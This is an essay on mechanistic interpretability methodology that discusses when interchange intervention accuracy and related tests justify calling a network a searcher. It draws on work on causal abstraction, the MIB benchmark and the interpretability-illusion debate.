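Researchers may be able to measure how similar two networks' algorithms are without naming either algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026) do this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* by altering parts of a network that don't matter for its behaviour. The resulting variants should still run the same algorithm. They then check whether the network's internal representations are more similar to those of its variants than to those of a second network. The similarity score is near 1 if neither is consistently closer, and 0 if the variants are always closer.

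Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four hand-written algorithms sorted the list, and two counted the numbers. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. They suggest that the score could therefore serve as a graded measure.

Researchers could extend this to search by building one reference network that runs breadth-first search and another that counts edges, then comparing a trained network with both. But a low similarity score would be hard to interpret, because the trained network might run the same search and represent it differently.

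### Reporting properties instead of a label

Researchers can also drop the label and report what their experiments measured. For a path-finding network, this could include how many steps ahead its activations represent, how many alternative routes they hold, and how often changing the activations changes the answer. Each result should include the path lengths tested.

A report on the chess network could state how reliably probes find the third and later moves, and how much patching the third move's square lowers the log odds of the right move. Readers could use these results without deciding whether the network plans or matches patterns. The report would have to list what the network represents separately from what affects its output, because in the forgotten puzzles the network can represent a winning line and still play another move.

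Properties also depend on how researchers measure them. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) looked for the circuit that GPT-2-small uses to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings from published code, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. Mahale then summarized each circuit in a short statement about its size and main layers. Two combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that the circuit is mainly in early layers, and the second most common was that it is in late ones.

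Some of the disagreement came from comparing circuits of different sizes. When Mahale compared only the layers of same-size circuits, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. The study covers one model and one task, but it suggests that even a modest claim about where in a model something happens needs checking under several reasonable settings.

The main argument against a list of properties is that it predicts less than an algorithm does. Suppose we know that a network represents three steps ahead, and that copying the third step from another graph changes its answer in 80% of swaps. If someone removes an edge from a new graph, we can't tell from these facts which vertex the network will name. Breadth-first search predicts that it will name the first vertex on the shortest remaining route. It also predicts the new answer after each swap, rather than just how often the answer changes.

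Geiger and colleagues argue that such predictions matter because researchers see only a small sample of what a system does, may want to know how it will behave after further training, and have no complete list of instances for most tasks. They also cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn solutions with short descriptions. If so, a compact algorithm that fits the tested inputs is more likely to fit new ones.

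Describing a network as an algorithm gives definite predictions even where the description is wrong. If breadth-first search fails on a third of swaps and nobody can tell in advance which third, its predictions for new graphs are unreliable in the same way. A list of properties can become more predictive. For example, if researchers found that the number of steps a network represents grows regularly with its number of layers, they could predict how many steps a deeper network represents without calling either network a searcher.

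Researchers can compare the two kinds of description by setting aside some graphs and writing down what each description predicts before running the swaps. The algorithm must predict a specific vertex for each swap, while the list of properties may predict only a rate, such as a changed answer in 80% of cases. If the algorithm predicts the right vertex no more often than a simple guess based on edge counts, the word "search" adds nothing to the measurements.

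## What interchange intervention accuracy is enough to call a network a searcher?

Researchers do not seem to have agreed on a score above which a high-level model counts as a description of a network. They use working thresholds that suit their own experiments, and these thresholds apply to different measurements.

The combined models in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* had to reach an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, 0.95, 0.9 or 0.8 on the inputs assigned to them. Pîslar and colleagues don't argue for any of these levels. They ask what it would mean if 70% of swaps succeeded, since the high-level model could then be mostly right or completely misleading.

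Their logic task shows that 0.8 can be too low, since every model, single or combined, covered all the inputs at that threshold. In one of these models, the layer stores the truth value X, and in another it stores X after its own "not" has been applied. We can't use a threshold of 0.8 to choose between them.

Li and colleagues use a much higher threshold of 0.98, but they apply it to the density of the groups they find (the share of pairs that work in both directions), not to IIA. For the score over all inputs, they give only a rule of thumb: a nearly perfect score may be good enough, a score at chance is uninformative, and anything in between needs further investigation.

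Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, treat IIA as a matter of degree. The higher it is, the more confidently we can reason about the high-level model in place of the network. They say that 100% is uncommon in practice and cite scores of around 85% from their earlier work on the language model Alpaca, even on inputs unlike those used to find the alignment. They regard an IIA of 4%, in a model that solves the task more than 90% of the time, as a failure to find anything.

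### The same score on different tasks

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, provides scores for several tasks and language models under the same rules. It uses pairs of base and source inputs fixed in advance and keeps only examples that the model answers correctly. The benchmark ranks methods against each other, so it doesn't need a pass mark.

One of its baselines copies the whole activation vector at the chosen position instead of looking for a subspace that holds one variable. Comparing a score with this baseline shows how much of the score comes from finding the variable and how much from copying everything. The table gives this comparison for distributed alignment search. Each cell gives the average IIA over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

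| Task and variable | Model | Distributed alignment search | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: finished answer | Gemma-2 2B | 95% (100%) | 62% (100%) |
| Multiple choice: position of the answer | Gemma-2 2B | 79% (96%) | 43% (69%) |
| Multiple choice: position of the answer | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 76% (96%) | 42% (95%) |
| Facts about cities: country | Gemma-2 2B | 57% (67%) | 49% (57%) |
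| Two-digit addition: carry | Gemma-2 2B | 31% (37%) | 30% (36%) |
| Two-digit addition: carry | Llama-3.1 8B | 52% (66%) | 35% (46%) |

The 100% in the first row is expected, because the model will give the source's answer if an experimenter copies everything from a layer where the model has already computed that answer. A path-finding network would pass the same test if the copied vector contained the name of the final vertex, whether the network had found that vertex by search or by a shortcut.

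The answer's position is a more demanding variable. In one of the benchmark's tests, the source differs from the base in both the position of its answer and the letters used for the choices. When the source's position is swapped in, the model should name the base's letter at that position, which is the answer to neither question. In Gemma-2, distributed alignment search does much better than copying the whole vector. In Qwen-2.5, the two methods are almost equal at the best layer, perhaps because the vector there holds the position but not yet the answer. The 96% is still evidence that the model uses the position, but the learned subspace adds little to that evidence.

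The last three rows show how hard it is to interpret a middling score. Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of success for the carry in Llama, where the best layer reaches 66%. They generally take the set of results that includes Gemma-2's 67% for a city's country as evidence that the model stores such attributes separately. A threshold of 0.65 would pass both scores, but the tasks use different mixtures of pairs, so nearly identical scores can deserve different readings.

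A low score is also hard to interpret because the network may lack the variable or may store it in a way that linear methods can't find. Mueller and colleagues suggest both possibilities for the carry variable in these models, and both would apply to a frontier that failed the test.

### A score depends on which inputs are in the sample

Overall IIA is an average over pairs of inputs, so it depends on how often each kind of pair occurs. Suppose a path-finding network searches only on inputs with short routes, which make up 80% of its inputs. Swaps succeed 98% of the time between two short-route inputs, 50% of the time between a short-route and a long-route input, and 20% of the time between two long-route inputs.

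If the experimenter draws base and source at random, 64% of pairs are short-short, 32% are mixed and 4% are long-long. The overall score is

$$0.64 \times 0.98 + 0.32 \times 0.50 + 0.04 \times 0.20 \approx 0.80$$

A network that fails in a fifth of swaps, whatever the route length, gets the same score.

The score of the network that searches short routes also changes with the test set, even though the network stays the same:

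| Share of inputs with short routes | Overall IIA |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.80 |
| 92% | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.98 |

A researcher could get this network past a threshold of 0.9 just by including fewer long routes in the test set. This could also happen by accident if the test set consists of random graphs, which often have short routes.

### Swaps that should change the answer

Pairs that aren't informative, because the swap should leave the answer unchanged, can inflate the overall score. Suppose 60% of pairs predict no change and all of them pass. If the overall IIA is 0.85, the score on the informative pairs is

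$$\frac{0.85 - 0.60}{0.40} = 0.625$$

More than a third of the swaps that could have supported the hypothesis have failed, which the 0.85 conceals.

The lowest score on informative pairs consistent with these numbers is 0.625. If only 90% of the no-change pairs passed, they would contribute 0.54 to the total, and the score on informative pairs would be 0.775, but some swaps would then change answers they should leave alone. Researchers therefore need to report both scores. The no-change pairs are still worth running to detect such unwanted changes, but they shouldn't count as evidence that the network uses the variable.

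This calculation helps interpret the benchmark's middling scores. For the facts about cities, Mueller and colleagues balanced the prompts so that half of the swaps should change the answer. A subspace with no effect would score about 50%, so the 67% for the country means at least 34% accuracy on informative pairs, where the swap should change the answer. For the carry, about three quarters of the pairs are informative, because half were chosen to be and about half of the remaining random pairs also are. A subspace with no effect would score only about 25%, so Llama's 66% means at least about 55% accuracy on informative pairs. The carry result, which they call faint, may therefore be the better of the two, but we can't be sure without separate scores for informative and uninformative pairs.

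Scores on informative pairs need a baseline too. In a task with two possible answers, a swap that scrambles the activations could produce the predicted answer half the time. In a path-finding task with eight possible answers, random guessing would produce it an eighth of the time. A score of 0.6 would therefore be poor evidence that the swap transfers something relevant in the first task, but fairly good evidence in the second.

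It may not transfer a search result, though. An informative pair rules out a subspace that does nothing, but a network that counts edges can also change its answer as predicted. Suppose an experimenter runs 400 informative swaps and compares the network's answers with the predictions of two high-level models, breadth-first search and a shortcut that picks the neighbour with the most edges. The two models make the same prediction for 300 swaps, and the network's answer matches it every time. For the other 100, its answer matches search 40 times and the shortcut 60 times.

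The search model's IIA of 85% on informative pairs is not convincing evidence of search, because the shortcut's is 90%. Only the 100 swaps on which the models disagree can help us choose between them, and the shortcut is right on more of those.

### How many swaps are enough?

Since researchers usually test a sample of pairs, the score also has a margin of error. If 190 of 200 swaps succeed, the observed IIA is 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) of about 0.91 to 0.97. This would be strong evidence that the true rate is above 0.9, but not that it is above 0.95.

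This assumes that the 200 swaps are independent, which they aren't if they share inputs. Suppose the experimenter used 20 source graphs and copied the frontier from each into ten base graphs. The network failed to compute the right frontier for one source graph, so all ten swaps from that graph failed. The result is still 190 out of 200, but those 190 successes come from only 19 of 20 source graphs. The interval for 19 out of 20 runs from about 0.76 to 0.99.

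Most cases fall between these extremes. Resampling whole graphs, along with all the swaps that involve them, gives a better interval than resampling individual swaps. Researchers could also use each graph only once, but this requires many more graphs.

Reporting the best result from many locations also inflates the score. Suppose an experimenter tests 60 locations in a network, all unrelated to the frontier, and each swap has an even chance of succeeding. With 200 independent swaps per location, the best of the 60 will probably score around 58%. The experimenter should therefore choose the location on one set of graphs and report its score on another. This is more important for learned alignments, which are chosen from infinitely many subspaces.

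### When the alignment does the work

A high score on informative pairs can still come from the alignment instead of the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, under several assumptions, a sufficiently complex alignment can match any network to any algorithm. The most important assumption is that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart. The alignment can then compute what the algorithm would do from the activations, and insert activations that make the network give that answer. The proof also assumes that the network solves the task, but the paper's experiments show that an alignment can succeed even when the network can't solve it.

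One experiment used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the name that appears twice came first or second. The researchers tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the larger models learned the task, but with a non-linear alignment, untrained models of every size had perfect IIA.

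The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex alignment gave a nearly perfect IIA from the start of training. Linear alignments approached that level only as the model learned, which suggests that they depend more on what the network has learned. However, their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may have been doing part of the task.

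In a small network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, linear alignments became much less accurate in the third layer, while non-linear ones were almost perfectly accurate in every layer. We can't tell from the score whether the more flexible alignment found information that the linear one missed or supplied the missing computation itself.

The two possibilities lead to different predictions for new inputs. When the researchers tested the sentence alignment on names that weren't used to train it, its IIA was low. The alignment had apparently captured something about the particular names instead of a general variable. One could run a similar test on a path-finding network by training the alignment on graphs with one set of vertex names and testing it on graphs with another. The network should have been trained on both sets, because otherwise it might fail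 for reasons unrelated to the alignment.

An untrained network may be too weak a control. A trained network that counts edges has learned much more about graphs than a random one, so an alignment might more easily construct a search from what it has learned. A better control would be a network of the same size trained on data that rewards counting edges. If the search model scores equally well on this control and the network being tested, the score isn't evidence of search in either.

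Networks that search only short routes offer another control. Suppose a network can search up to nine edges, and the experimenter fits a separate alignment to longer routes, where the network has no search result to find. This alignment should score low on new graphs. If it scores as high as the one for short routes, the alignment is probably doing the search. If it does score low, the drop in IIA past nine edges is some of the best evidence that the short-route alignment describes the network, even though the drop lowers the overall score.

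### A route that the network doesn't use

Restricting alignments to linear subspaces doesn't remove the problem entirely. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a swap can change the output by a route that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units and an output:

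$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The number passes through h₃. The unit h₁ also holds it, but has no effect on the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output, but it is always 0.

If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the activations along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes the base's hidden units to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the experimenter had found where the network stores x. This works for every pair of numbers, so IIA is 100%. But the swap works by using the difference in h₁, which doesn't affect the output, to activate h₂, which is normally 0.

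They found something similar in GPT-2-small, using sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. They learned a single direction for name order in an MLP layer that earlier research had found to contribute little to this task. All their pairs were informative. Their main measure was how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. At 0% the preference is unchanged, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name on average.

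| What the experimenter copied | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its nullspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

(The nullspace part of a direction is the part that a particular set of weights turns into zero. In the residual stream it isn't entirely without effect, since copying it alone reduced the preference by 13.9%.)

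Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, the model's main channel. Copying the direction there changed most answers, and most of this effect remained after the removal, so Makelov and colleagues conclude that the model uses that direction. In the MLP layer, copying a single direction had a large effect even though copying the whole layer had none, and most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that does not influence the output by itself.

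Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They point out that the direction in the MLP layer changed only 4.2% of answers, so anyone using IIA would have dismissed it. They also show that measuring the drop in preference for the right name can mislead. If a swap lowers that name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference falls by about half, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure by arguing that several parts of a network often contribute to one signal. If swapping any one of three parts halved the preference, swapping all three would change the answer, although each part alone would have an IIA near zero.

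In path-finding networks that add a search signal to a count of edges, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) could miss a search signal too weak to change the answer by itself, while measuring the change in preference could make a negligible signal look important. Researchers could report both measures, but only IIA shows whether the high-level model predicts the answer.

The small copying network is harder to settle. Wu and colleagues argue that the test for an illusion would also reject h₃, the unit that carries the number. They remove the part of this direction that can't affect the output, swap along the rest, and get 1.8 instead of 5. But the formula for a swap requires a vector of length 1, and theirs is shorter. Scaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5. The same is true of the supposedly illusory direction, so the test doesn't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues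 call the distinction artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden units makes the two directions exchange roles.

The two groups agree more about what a good experiment requires. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned a direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to match a dummy model that returns the source's answer, and they say it should be tested on examples not used to find it. For a search hypothesis, the test graphs should also require the network to combine the copied frontier with the base graph's edges, so that the source's answer would be wrong.

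### Conditions in place of a cutoff

These results suggest that researchers should call a network a searcher only if it meets several conditions, whatever its overall interchange intervention accuracy. This is an inference from the evidence above, not an established standard.

A claim that a network searches should name the class of inputs it covers, such as graphs with routes of up to nine edges. It should also state what share of all inputs, including those the network answers incorrectly, belongs to that class. Researchers should fix the class before they run the final test, then report interchange intervention accuracy on the informative pairs within it, with an uncertainty interval that accounts for pairs sharing inputs.

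The search model should also predict the network's output better than the best shortcut model does on swaps where the two models predict different outputs. The comparison is fair only if the shortcut model has its own variable, such as the neighbour with the most edges, and researchers look for that variable with the same kind of alignment and the same number of dimensions. They should try several shortcut models, because a weak one would be easy to beat. If the search model does better on only 60 of 100 such swaps, the network probably uses both methods, and "searcher" would be too strong.

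The same procedure should fail on an untrained network and, if possible, on a trained one that relies on a shortcut. Researchers should choose the type of alignment in advance and test it on new graphs.

Finally, the test should cover several search steps together. A high score on one step may reflect only a value that any method would compute, and an average over steps can hide complete failure at one of them. If swaps of the first four frontiers always succeed and swaps of the fifth never do, the average is 80%, but the network has completed only four steps of the search.

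Testing the steps together can also show how they are connected. If the experimenter replaces only the frontier after step 1, the frontier after step 2 should change as breadth-first search predicts. If the experimenter also holds the second frontier at its original value, the final answer should stay the same, provided the search passes its results forward only through the frontier. If the answer changes, the first frontier must affect it by some other route. Variables that pass separate tests could still fail these joint tests.

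Two invented networks show how far these conditions can differ from a single cutoff:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall IIA | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Class of inputs in the claim | all graphs | routes of up to nine edges |
| Share of all graphs | 100% | 70% |
| IIA on informative pairs in the class | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| Disagreements that search wins against the shortcut | 20 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
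| IIA on informative pairs in an untrained network | 0.30 | 0.13 |

A threshold of 0.8 would accept A and reject B. But A scores high only because the predicted result is no change for 85% of its pairs, and it does barely better than an untrained network on the rest. B scores low overall because it doesn't search on long routes, which the claim about it doesn't cover. If B also passes the test of several steps, there is a good case for calling it a searcher on routes of up to nine edges.

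If a network fails the conditions, the evidence doesn't support the search hypothesis being tested, but the network may still search. It may use a different search algorithm, store the frontier non-linearly, or override the search result in a later layer, as the chess network sometimes does.

### Is a fixed threshold easier to enforce?

Reviewers can check a single number quickly, and readers can use it to compare papers. A list of conditions leaves more to judgement, and a researcher who wants a particular result can choose a convenient class of inputs or a weak shortcut model. The conditions also need cutoffs, since someone has to decide how often the search model must match the network when the search and shortcut models disagree.

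But a fixed threshold is only easy to enforce if everyone calculates the score in the same way. Otherwise researchers can pass it without changing the network, by including fewer long routes, adding pairs where no change is expected, or using a more flexible alignment. Readers can't detect any of these choices from the score alone.

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues shows how to remove some of this freedom. It fixes the pairs in advance and keeps a private test set that researchers can't use to develop their methods. For the sentences with two names, the private set contains names that don't appear in the public data. A similar benchmark for search could fix the graphs, the informative pairs, the rival shortcuts and the permitted alignments. It would then be reasonable to set a threshold, such as requiring the lower end of the interval on informative pairs to exceed 0.9.

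Such a threshold would apply only to that benchmark. The 0.9 would have no special meaning for a network tested on different graphs or with a different number of possible answers, so researchers would have to choose a new threshold for each new task.
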